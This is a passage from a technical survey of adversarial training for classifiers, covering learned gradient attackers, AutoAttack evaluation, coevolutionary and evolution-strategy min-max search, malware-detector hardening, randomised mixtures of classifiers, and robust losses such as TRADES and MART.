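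On CIFAR-10, the protection against FGSM almost disappeared. At Hamm and Mehra's smallest perturbation limit, training with the attack network and the penalty reduced the error under attack networks from 50.4% to 23.9%, close to the ordinary classifier's clean error of 22.2%. Under FGSM, the same training reduced the error only from 76.6% to 73.1%, whereas the FGSM defence with its penalty reduced it to 48.1%. The classifier was robust almost only to the kind of attacker it was trained against. This agrees with the failure of the naive attacker, which also had to work without gradients. Omitting the penalty made little difference on CIFAR-10.

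None of these experiments tested the classifiers with PGD, so the true worst-case error rates may be higher.

### Learning the steps of the attack

An attacker can also keep PGD's repeated gradient computations and learn only how to turn gradients into steps. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) first checked whether better steps would help. On MNIST, they replaced PGD's fixed step size with a line search, which tries a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Robust accuracy under the line-search attack was 86.1% after PGD training and 88.0% after training with the line search. The search needs many extra loss evaluations, so Xiong and Hsieh trained a recurrent network to choose the steps instead.

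A recurrent network has a hidden state h that carries information from one step to the next. For each coordinate of the image separately, the current gradient g updates the state, and the state determines the step:

h ← tanh(U g + W h), step = tanh(V h)

The step changes the coordinate, and a projection returns the result to the allowed set. All coordinates share the weights U, W and V, but each has its own hidden state. With a hidden state of ten numbers, U and V have ten weights each and W has 100, so the optimiser has 120 weights.

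If the state is a single number, with U = 1, W = 0.5 and V = 0.1, and the gradients at three successive steps are 1, 1 and −0.2, then the state becomes 0.76, 0.88 and 0.24, and the optimiser moves by 0.076, 0.088 and 0.024. The third gradient is slightly negative, but the optimiser still moves forward a little because the state also depends on the earlier gradients. PGD would take a full step back because it uses only the sign of the current gradient.

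Xiong and Hsieh remove the constant terms that such networks usually contain. With these terms, the optimiser would still change δ when the gradient and the state are zero, and so would move δ away from a maximum it had already found. They train the optimiser to raise the loss at all ten steps of the attack, with weight 1 for the first step, 2 for the second and so on. They train the classifier only on the final perturbation.

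They compared the optimiser with PGD-10 and with L2LDA, a convolutional attacker by Jang and colleagues (2019) that has about 501,000 weights. They also combined it with the TRADES loss. The robust accuracy in the table is the lowest under several attacks, including PGD-100, Carlini-Wagner and the learned attackers:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, robust | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, robust |
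|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 81.1% | 40.8% | 86.3% | 45.1% |
| L2LDA | 77.5% | 34.3% | 85.3% | 44.2% |
| Learned optimiser | 81.2% | 42.9% | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| TRADES with PGD-10 | 78.1% | 45.9% | 85.9% | 52.7% |
| TRADES with learned optimiser | 80.8% | 47.2% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The learned optimiser added between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points, much less than switching from the ordinary adversarial loss to TRADES did. It took 2.2 times as long per epoch as PGD training on VGG-16. All methods in the comparison used ten attack steps, so the PGD baseline had less than half the computing time. The results do not show whether PGD with twice as many steps would have matched the learned optimiser. L2LDA took more than seven times as long as the learned optimiser and did worse than PGD training on both networks.

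The learned optimiser was useful as an attack mainly because it increased the loss quickly. On the PGD-trained VGG-16, ten learned steps reduced accuracy to 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for PGD-10 and 40.8% for PGD-100. Forty learned steps reduced it to 40.7%, so the optimiser continued to work beyond the ten steps for which Xiong and Hsieh had trained it.

*A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) restricts the learned part further. At each step, the attacker chooses one of seven operations: a step along the gradient or its sign, either of these with momentum, uniform or Gaussian noise, or no change. Ten steps allow about 282 million sequences. The attacker turns the current gradient into a vector and scores each operation by how well it matches this vector. It then samples an operation according to the scores and sets the step size to a weighted average of five candidates. Sampling has no useful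 derivative, so training uses a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, to pass gradients back to the attacker's weights.

Against fixed, already robust CIFAR-10 models, A2 was only slightly stronger than PGD. The accuracy of a wide ResNet trained with TRADES and perturbed weights was 60.2% under PGD-10 and 59.6% under ten steps of A2. Twenty steps of A2 reduced it to 59.3%, slightly below the 59.5% under PGD-100. Choosing the operations made a ten-step attack only about 7% slower. Xu and colleagues report that training with A2 generally improved robustness, including under AutoAttack. But differences of about half a percentage point suggest that, on these models, PGD was already close to the best perturbations that a learned gradient attack could find.

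### Variety and tests with AutoAttack

A deterministic attack network returns the same perturbation for the same input, while PGD with random starts can reach different peaks of the loss. Suppose the loss on an image is high at both δ = 1 and δ = −1, and the attacker outputs 1. Training can then lower the loss at 1 and leave it high at −1. Once the attacker moves to −1, the loss at 1 can rise again. Jang and colleagues designed L2LDA to produce more varied attacks over several steps. The next section covers methods that maintain a population of attackers.

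The variety did not make L2LDA clearly more robust than PGD training. On MNIST, Jang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 94.6%, five points above the 89.6% reported for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When Croce and Hein tested both networks with AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, L2LDA's accuracy was 88.0% and the PGD-trained network's was 88.5%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for nearly all of L2LDA's drop. The two versions of Auto-PGD, which do use gradients, left its accuracy at about 94%, so the network's gradients evidently failed to lead these attacks to many of its errors. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered L2LDA's reported accuracy by a more typical amount, from 37.4% to 35.0%.

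*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* also reports much higher numbers, which deserve more suspicion. Jiang and colleagues added their gradient attacker to adversarial interpolation training, a method by Zhang and Xu that attacks an image by changing its internal features relative to those of a second image, and softens the labels during training. On CIFAR-10, this combination had an accuracy of 80.9% under PGD-20 and 73.5% under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 75.3% and 61.7% for interpolation training alone. Croce and Hein tested a model by Zhang and Xu that was apparently trained with the original method. Its accuracy was 36.5% under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 68.7%. They did not test the version with the learned attacker, but its results come from the same kinds of attack that had overestimated the original model's robustness by more than 30 points.

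## Evolutionary search and populations of attackers and defenders

Most of the attacks described so far follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but that gradient is not always available. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, a remote model may return only its answers, and a computer program can't be varied continuously. In other cases the gradient exists but is a poor guide for the attack, because the loss has many separate maxima or because training has masked the gradient. Evolutionary algorithms need only the value of the loss. They make random changes to a population of candidates and keep those that score best. Danskin's theorem allows the perturbation to be found this way.

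### Gradients on binary inputs

Gradients can sometimes be used even when inputs are discrete. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise malicious Windows programs. Its input is a list of 22,761 zeros and ones, each showing whether the program calls a particular system function. The attacker may add calls but not remove them, since removing one could break the program. A program that calls 100 of these functions therefore has 2²²⁶⁶¹ allowed variants.

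The network also accepts fractional inputs, so the attack can take 50 gradient steps of size 0.02 between 0 and 1 and round the result at the end. Deterministic rounding sets a feature to 1 if its value exceeds a fixed threshold. Randomised rounding draws a new threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.4 becomes 1 with a probability of 0.4. Another attack adds one function per step, the one with the largest derivative. The table shows the evasion rate, which is the share of malicious test programs that the detector accepts as harmless. The last column is an attack by Grosse and colleagues that raises the network's "harmless" output instead of its loss:

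| Training attack | No attack | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | One function per step | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| One function per step | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 7.9% | 98.6% |

Each detector resisted the attack it had trained against, but only randomised rounding gave much protection against the others. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the variety of malicious inputs, since randomised rounding trained the network on about four times as many distinct ones as ordinary training did. The false alarm rate rose from 8.2% to 11.8%.

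### Competitive coevolution

When no gradient is available, competitive coevolution can search for both sides of the min-max problem. It keeps one population of solutions, such as classifiers, and one population of tests, such as attacks. Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, cite an early success by Hillis, who evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list) together with the lists used to test them. With θ for a solution and δ for a test, the method works as follows:

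1. Draw both populations at random.
2. Let solutions meet tests, and record the loss L(θ, δ) of each encounter.
3. Give a solution high fitness if its losses are low, and a test high fitness if the losses it causes are high.
4. Select the fitter members of each population, make copies with small random changes (mutations), and let good copies replace weak members.
5. Return to step 2.

The toy game from the first section, with L = (θ − δ)² and both θ and δ between −1 and 1, shows how much a solution's fitness depends on the opponents present. Suppose the solutions are θ = −0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and the tests are δ = −1 and 0.4. The solutions' highest losses against these tests are 0.81, 1.44 and 3.24, so θ = −0.5 ranks first. However, its true worst case is δ = 1, where its loss is 2.25, while the loss for θ = 0.2 never exceeds 1.44. If mutation changes the test δ = 0.4 to 0.9, the highest loss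 for θ = −0.5 rises to 1.96 and θ = 0.2 ranks first.

The alternating version evolves the solutions against fixed tests, then evolves the tests against the new solutions, which stay fixed. The parallel version mutates both populations in the same step, so it evaluates new solutions against new tests. Alternation takes twice as many steps for the same number of generations, but it lets each population adapt to the latest version of the other.

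### Evolution strategies and Danskin's theorem

Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Application of Danskin's Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization*, replaced the population of solutions with a single solution that moves along an estimated gradient. They obtain the estimate from an evolution strategy, which samples candidates from a normal distribution around the current point. With the test fixed at a worst response δ*, the estimated gradient is

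(1/(σN)) · Σ L(θ + σεᵢ, δ*) εᵢ

The N vectors εᵢ are standard normal noise, and σ sets the size of the changes. In the earlier example L = θδ − δ²/2, the worst response at θ = 1 is δ = 1, and the true slope with respect to θ is 1. With δ held at 1, σ = 0.1 and the two noise values +1 and −1, the losses are 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1. With the noise value +1 alone, it would be 6. An estimate from one noise value can therefore be far off, and using opposite pairs reduces the error.

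Their algorithm, Reckless, repeats these steps:

1. Hold θ fixed and search for the δ with the highest loss, restarting the search several times to avoid poor local maxima.
2. If this loss is the lowest worst-case loss so far, record θ as the best solution.
3. Hold δ fixed and lower the loss over θ with an evolution strategy, using a limited number of evaluations.
4. If θ has moved at a right angle to its previous move, or against it, restart from a random point.

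The restart rule handles cycling like that in the toy game, where successive moves reverse direction. When this happens, Reckless restarts elsewhere and keeps the best θ it has recorded.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues justify step 3 with the corollary of Mądry and colleagues about descent directions. Latorre and colleagues later disproved this corollary for cases where several responses tie for worst. One of the six test functions has such a tie at its solution, where δ = 0 and δ = 10 give the same loss.

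The experiments compared Reckless with both versions of coevolution and with minimax differential evolution (MMDE). MMDE saves evaluations by looking for further tests only against the solution that currently appears best. A solution that has already shown a loss of 3, for example, needs no more tests while another's highest loss so far is 1. The experiments measured regret, which is how much the returned solution's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible worst-case loss. Three of the six functions have a saddle point. Each algorithm had up to 100,000 evaluations and 60 independent runs per function.

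The regret of Reckless and MMDE fell steadily as the number of evaluations grew. Coevolution did not improve consistently, which the paper attributes to its lack of memory. MMDE scaled poorly on the two functions that allow more dimensions, which were tested with up to 50 variables per player. Reckless stayed consistent on one of them and did about as well as alternating coevolution on the other. However, the only statistically significant difference between two algorithms was Reckless's advantage over parallel coevolution. The coevolution settings also came from earlier problems and were not retuned.

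Reckless did best on a practical problem, designing a nine-parameter digital filter to minimize its largest error over all frequencies. Reckless had a median regret of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁶ for alternating coevolution, 4 × 10⁻³ for the parallel version and 5 × 10⁻³ for MMDE. The paper does not give the filters' errors, so the practical gain is unclear.

None of these experiments trained a neural network. The scaling tests allowed 10,000 evaluations per dimension, and at that rate a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, would need over 100 billion evaluations. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights in one forward and one backward pass, so evolution is more useful for finding attacks than for training the weights.

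### Evolving attacks on a malware detector

*MDEA* (Wang and Miikkulainen, 2020) trains a malware detector by gradient descent and generates the attacks with a genetic algorithm. The detector, MalConv, is a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes. The genetic algorithm searches over sequences built from ten kinds of modification, such as appending bytes, renaming sections or changing the program's entry point. For each malicious program, it starts with random sequences, scores each one by how harmless the detector rates the resulting program, and combines and mutates the best. MDEA then adds the programs that evade detection to the training set and retrains the detector.

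Over ten rounds, which took about 12 days, accuracy rose from 90% to about 93%. Training on randomly modified programs never raised accuracy above 91.2%, so the evolved sequences were more useful than random ones. But Wang and Miikkulainen do not report how often newly evolved attacks evaded the retrained detector, so the experiment doesn't establish how robust the detector was.

Unlike PGD, the search also had to deal with irreversible modifications, such as removing a program's digital signature. Once a sequence contained one, its descendants had fewer options left, and progress stalled. Wang and Miikkulainen call these descendants dead species. They gave irreversible modifications a low probability, which raised average accuracy by 1% but only delayed the problem.

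### Cycling, disengagement and forgetting

Coevolution can cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation of a Bilinear Function* (Lehre, 2024) gives an example in which the solution and the test are both strings of n zeros and ones. If u is the number of ones in the solution minus a target value, and v is the corresponding number for the test, the payoff is uv up to a constant. Solutions are selected to raise the payoff and tests to lower it. This is a discrete version of the game with payoff xy, in which simultaneous gradient steps diverge.

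Lehre's algorithm compares whole pairs, each made up of a solution u and a test v. The pair (u₁, v₁) dominates (u₂, v₂) if u₁v₂ ≥ u₁v₁ ≥ u₂v₁. This means that the first solution scores no higher on its own test than on the second test, and at least as high on its own test as the second solution does. For example, (2, 1) dominates (−1, 2), since 4 ≥ 2 ≥ −1. In turn, (−1, 2) dominates (−2, −1), which dominates (1, −2), which dominates (2, 1). All four pairs are equally far from the optimum at (0, 0), so selection could cycle through them without making progress.

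Disengagement occurs when one population becomes too strong for the other to learn from it. Suppose a solution passes a test only if it has at least as many ones as the test. If the solution has 2 ones and the test has 90, every slight mutation of it also fails, so all the mutants have the same fitness and selection among them is random.

Forgetting means that a population loses an ability once its current opponents no longer require it. In an example from neural networks, Hamm and Mehra repeatedly retrained an MNIST classifier, and it lost much of its resistance to early attacks.

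An archive of earlier opponents counters forgetting and can also stop cycles. In the toy game, a defender that keeps both attacks, δ = 1 and δ = −1, settles at the min-max solution, θ = 0, which minimizes the average loss over the two. This result depends on how often each attack appears in the archive. With two copies of δ = 1 and one of δ = −1, the average loss is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the worst-case loss is 1.78 instead of 1.

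Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, retrained malware detectors in effect on such an archive. The detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no useful gradient. The attacker, MAB-malware, learns by trial and error which program modifications evade the detector, then discards those it does not need. In each round, it attacks the newest detector, and the defender retrains on the original data and all earlier successful attacks. The table shows the evasion rates for three malware families, with a new attack on each final detector:

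| Malware family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

Against DCRat, the attacker produced 155 successful programs in each of three rounds before it failed, so one round barely helped. Against Strab, it produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 in successive rounds, so a temporary fall in successful attacks did not mean that the defence had converged.

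The evidence only weakly supports Jurečková and colleagues' interpretation of the results as near-total immunity and an approximate Nash equilibrium. They used only 250 malicious programs per family, and the percentages imply test sets of about 50. No evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. The paper reports that the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118 for Strab, but an evasion rate of 1.9% corresponds to a single program. Every test used MAB-malware, the same attacker as in training. The experiment also did not include a version that discarded old attacks, so it can't isolate the effect of the archive.

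### What runtime theory proves

Runtime theory studies how the number of evaluations an evolutionary algorithm needs grows with problem size. Lehre and Lin study the pass-or-fail problem from the disengagement example, which they call DIAGONAL. Its optimum is a solution and a test that both consist entirely of ones. They prove that a standard evolutionary algorithm, which treats a solution and a test as one candidate, almost certainly needs exponential time even to get near this optimum. All passing pairs are equally good, so once the algorithm finds one, it moves among them at random.

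The coevolutionary algorithm updates the two sides in turn. If the solution has 2 ones and the test has 3, a mutated solution with 3 ones passes and survives. A test with 4 ones then defeats this solution, and repeating this process moves both towards the optimum. Lehre and Lin prove that the expected time is polynomial if mutations are rare enough and each generation has enough offspring. Their analysis starts with both strings at all zeros, so the two sides start evenly matched.

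For the game with payoff uv, Lehre proves that the pairwise algorithm comes close to the optimum in expected polynomial time, despite the possible cycles. The proof applies only when the test's target exceeds 80% of n by a margin, the solution's target is near zero, and each population has at least 2,000 · ln n members (about 9,200 for strings of length 100). It also uses a mutation rate so low that only about 1% of copies contain any change. In Lehre's experiments, the algorithm found the exact optimum for any targets. Above a certain mutation rate, however, the algorithm needs exponential time on any problem, with overwhelming probability.

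These proofs concern problems much simpler than training a deep network. In both problems, the payoff depends only on the number of ones in each string, whereas an image classifier's loss depends on millions of real-valued weights and thousands of colour values, and has many local maxima. The proofs show that coevolution can succeed where a simpler search fails, but they do not show whether it would train a robust network.

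### Populations as mixed strategies

A population can also represent a mixed strategy, in which a player draws one member at random for each encounter. If a solution's fitness is its average result against all tests, that fitness equals its expected result against a test drawn at random. The finished classifier can also be a mixture of several networks, with one chosen at random to make each prediction. Averaging the networks' outputs would instead produce a deterministic classifier.

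*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* proves that its game between a classifier and an attacker has no pure Nash equilibrium, so no deterministic classifier withstands every attack. This is because defending against a particular attack typically changes the classifier's output near its decision boundary, which moves the boundary and exposes other points. The result depends on the game, since the simpler model that Balcan and colleagues studied has a pure equilibrium.

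Adding a second classifier has two opposite effects. An attack that fools only one of them now succeeds only some of the time, but the attacker can also exploit inputs on which only the new classifier is weak. Suppose two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, divide the test inputs as follows, and the mixture uses each with a probability of one half:

| Inputs on which an attack can fool | Share of inputs | Error added to h₁ | Error added to h₂ | Error added to the mixture |
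|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only h₁ | 5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Only h₂ | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Either, but not both at once | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Both at once | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 55% | 35% | 50% | 32.5% |

The mixture does better than either classifier alone, although h₂ is much weaker than h₁. The gain comes from the inputs that need a different perturbation for each classifier. If the share on which only h₂ is weak rose from 20% to 30%, the mixture's error would be 37.5%, and h₁ alone would do better.

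Mixing classifiers therefore helps only if training gives them different weaknesses. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* constructs the second classifier so that attacks that work on the first fail on it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* argues that the theory must let the attacker randomise too, and gives what it calls the first algorithms for learning an approximately optimal mixture.

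Choosing the probabilities is the easier part of this problem. For fixed classifiers with probabilities qᵢ, the objective on one example is

max over δ in S of Σ qᵢ L(θᵢ, x + δ, y)

For each δ, the sum is linear in the probabilities, so its maximum over δ is convex in them. Subgradient descent can find the best probabilities if the attack finds the true maximum. The problem remains non-convex in the networks' weights, and each attack step needs a forward-backward pass through every network in the mixture. With PGD-7 and two networks, updating both takes 16 passes.

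### Testing a randomised classifier

When a defense predicts with a randomly drawn network, it is easy to test it with an attack that is too weak. An attack that uses the gradient of one drawn network may find a perturbation that fools only that network. Averaging the gradients of all the networks removes the randomness, but the gradients can cancel. Suppose the loss of h₁ rises with δ and the loss of h₂ falls at the same rate. The average gradient is zero, so PGD does not move, although δ = 1 would fool h₁ and cause an error half the time. A convincing test must also attack the networks separately and in combination, then measure the error probability of the whole mixture at each perturbation found.

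AutoAttack's rule that an input must survive all four attacks can also make a randomised classifier look worse than it is. If a classifier has a 10% chance of misclassifying an input regardless of the attack, and each attack uses a new random draw, the classifier has a 34% chance of misclassifying that input at least once.

The mixture's advantage depends on a secret draw and a limited number of attempts, so the threat model must specify what the attacker knows and how often it may try. In the example above, an attacker that knows which network will be used can choose the right perturbation each time. The mixture's error is then 42.5%, the average of the two networks' separate errors, and h₁ alone would be safer. With unlimited attempts, the error rises to 55%, because the attacker eventually succeeds on every vulnerable input. A perturbation that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding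 at least once in five independent attempts.

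## Combining the adversarial loss with ordinary training

Robust networks usually misclassify more clean images than ordinary networks do, as Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Several methods are designed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Most of them keep PGD or FGSM as the attack and change the loss used to train the weights.

### Why the worst case costs clean accuracy

The min-max objective has no term for the clean input, and the point with the highest loss can lie among examples of another class.

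In a one-dimensional example, the training points are x = 0 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the classifier's score is w(x − 0.5). Any positive w classifies both points correctly, with a margin of 0.5w. If ε = 0.6, the attacker can move both points across the threshold, from 0 to 0.6 and from 1 to 0.4. The worst margin is then 0.5w − 0.6w = −0.1w, and the logistic loss at this margin is lowest at w = 0. PGD training would therefore shrink w to zero, giving every input a score of 0. The smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues ended in a similar state, predicting one class for every image.

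Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this overlap cross-over mixture. They found that in the seventh layer of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the outputs for clean images were clearly separated by class, but the outputs for PGD-20 examples were heavily mixed.

### The weighted sum

Early FGSM training kept the clean images in the loss:

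α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)

Here x′ is the attacked input, and Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5. With this equal weighting, the combined loss in the example above is lowest at w ≈ 4. The classifier then gets both clean examples right again, but it misclassifies both when they are attacked.

Chang, He and Li (2018), in *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks*, added a third term. After the FGSM step, a second step searches for a nearby point with a very different prediction, and the third term penalises the difference between the two predictions. They argued that the loss does not reliably track errors. If the first of three classes is correct, the probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0) give a wrong answer with a loss of 0.80, while (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give the right answer with a loss of 0.92.

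However, their formula is flawed because it computes the gradient for the second step at the first adversarial example, where the two predictions are identical and the difference between them is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so in exact arithmetic the second step changes nothing.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

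robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. If a model misclassifies 15 of 100 images and an attacker can flip 40 of the other 85, the robust error is 15% + 40% = 55%.

For a two-class model that predicts the sign of a score f(x), an input adds to the natural error if f(x)y ≤ 0. A correctly classified input adds to the boundary error if some allowed x′ has f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. This second condition does not involve the label, because any change to a correct answer is an error. Counts have no useful gradient, so the next step replaces each condition with a surrogate loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative:

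E[ φ(f(x)y) ] + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

This sum is never below the robust error. For several classes, the usual TRADES loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) contains the predicted probabilities, β = 1/λ, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two predictions agree. Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe the step to several classes as a heuristic, so the two-class theory does not fully cover the networks they trained. The bound also requires the true maximum over x′, which PGD only approximates.

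The attack in TRADES raises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean input, so the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy. The second term needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled images.

### What the losses penalise

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean input and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is −log 0.8 = 0.223, and the adversarial loss is −log 0.6 = 0.511. Their equal mixture is 0.367. The divergence is

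0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4) = 0.092

so TRADES with β = 6 gives 0.223 + 6 × 0.092 ≈ 0.77. If the clean probability rises to 0.99 and the perturbed one stays at 0.6, the three losses move in different directions:

| Loss | Clean 0.8, perturbed 0.6 | Clean 0.99, perturbed 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Equal mixture | 0.367 | 0.260 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.772 | 2.763 |

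If a model becomes more confident on the clean input but its prediction on the perturbed input stays the same, the adversarial loss does not change, because it depends only on the perturbed input. The mixture rewards the extra confidence, while TRADES penalises it because the two predictions now differ more. If the probability on the perturbed input is fixed at 0.6, the TRADES loss is lowest when the probability on the clean input is about 0.66, so a large β favours cautious predictions on clean images.

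Values are comparable only when they come from the same loss with the same weights on its terms, so the values within a column do not show which loss is better or stricter. With β = 1, for example, TRADES would give 0.315 for the first pair of predictions, which is less than the mixture gives, although the model is the same.

### Varying β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and kept everything else fixed. They tested it with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031:

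| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

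With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A loss that mixed clean and adversarial examples, as Kurakin and colleagues had proposed, reached 45.9% under attack and 85.3% on clean examples. In that comparison, it did no better than PGD training on either measure.

Most of TRADES's lead of almost ten points over PGD training came from other differences in training. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, trained the same kind of network with both methods and kept each run's most robust checkpoint. TRADES reached 51.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training reached 49.8%, with clean accuracies of 85.0% and 84.9%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that the original TRADES code and a later PGD implementation differed in weight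 decay, the attack's starting noise and how batch normalisation worked during the attack.

### Weighting misclassified examples

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether all training examples matter equally. They trained a network with PGD-10, then collected the 13% of clean training images that it got wrong and an equal number that it got right. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of these sets differently each time.

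Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robustness, while doing so for the correctly classified images made little difference. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD-10 had almost no effect. Adding a divergence penalty on these images, as in TRADES, raised robustness considerably, and more than adding it on the correctly classified images. For the misclassified images, the loss therefore mattered more than the strength of the attack.

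Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), minimises

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term of MART's loss is the adversarial cross-entropy, and the second lowers the probability of the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) weights the divergence. It is 0.2 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image, and 0.7 when that probability is 0.3. MART has no separate clean cross-entropy and uses the clean image only through the model's prediction for it.

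On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.4% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| TRADES, β = 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| MART, λ = 5 | 83.1% | 55.6% | 54.9% |

Weighting misclassified examples explains only part of MART's lead, because robustness also fell substantially when the term for the strongest wrong class was removed. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, but a gradient-free attack did no more damage than PGD, which is evidence against simple gradient masking. MART was also more stable than TRADES as λ varied from 0.5 to 50, but the plot includes only robust accuracy, so it does not show how a larger λ affects accuracy on clean images.

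### Strengthening the attack gradually

Another way to protect clean accuracy is to start training with weak attacks. Curriculum adversarial training, by Cai and colleagues, increases the number of PGD steps as training proceeds. Dynamic adversarial training, by Wang and colleagues (2019), requires the attack to come closer to a local maximum of the loss later in training. Both methods require the practitioner to choose a schedule.

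The friendly adversarial training of Zhang, Xu and colleagues stops the PGD attack on each image τ steps after the model first misclassifies it. With τ = 1, a ten-step attack that first succeeds at the fourth step stops after the fifth. Most attacks stop early while the network is weak, but they need more steps as it becomes more robust, so the training attack grows stronger without a fixed schedule. An attack that never succeeds runs for all ten steps, as in PGD training.

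Zhang, Xu and colleagues varied τ with the other settings fixed. Clean accuracy continued to fall as τ grew, but robust accuracy stopped rising at about τ = 2. They then compared the method with published results for the same kind of wide residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% |
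| Friendly, training ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly, training ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% |

They concluded that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean data. The table supports this only in comparison with PGD training, since networks of this kind reach about 95% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Combining early stopping with TRADES at β = 6 still sacrificed a little robustness for a larger gain in clean accuracy. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 56.6% to 56.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.6%.

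The early stop also allowed training with larger perturbations. When the training ε exceeded about 0.06, the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks dropped sharply, while networks trained with a small τ remained robust.

### Guidance from an ordinarily trained network

A robust network can also keep its predictions constant over a larger region than the threat model requires. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that adversarial training enlarges the margin too much along the attack directions, and considers this one cause of the lower clean accuracy. It uses a teacher network to keep the margin moderate.

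Helper-based training, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, adds a term to TRADES for this purpose. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it, the method doubles each PGD perturbation to create a helper example:

x_helper = x + 2(x′ − x)

If the attack moves a pixel by 0.03, the helper example moves it by 0.06, which is outside the allowed set. A network trained only on clean images guides the robust network's prediction for this point, so the robust network learns to resist the perturbation of 0.03 without having to give the same answer at 0.06. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) reports that helper examples raised clean accuracy in several existing methods without lowering robust accuracy.

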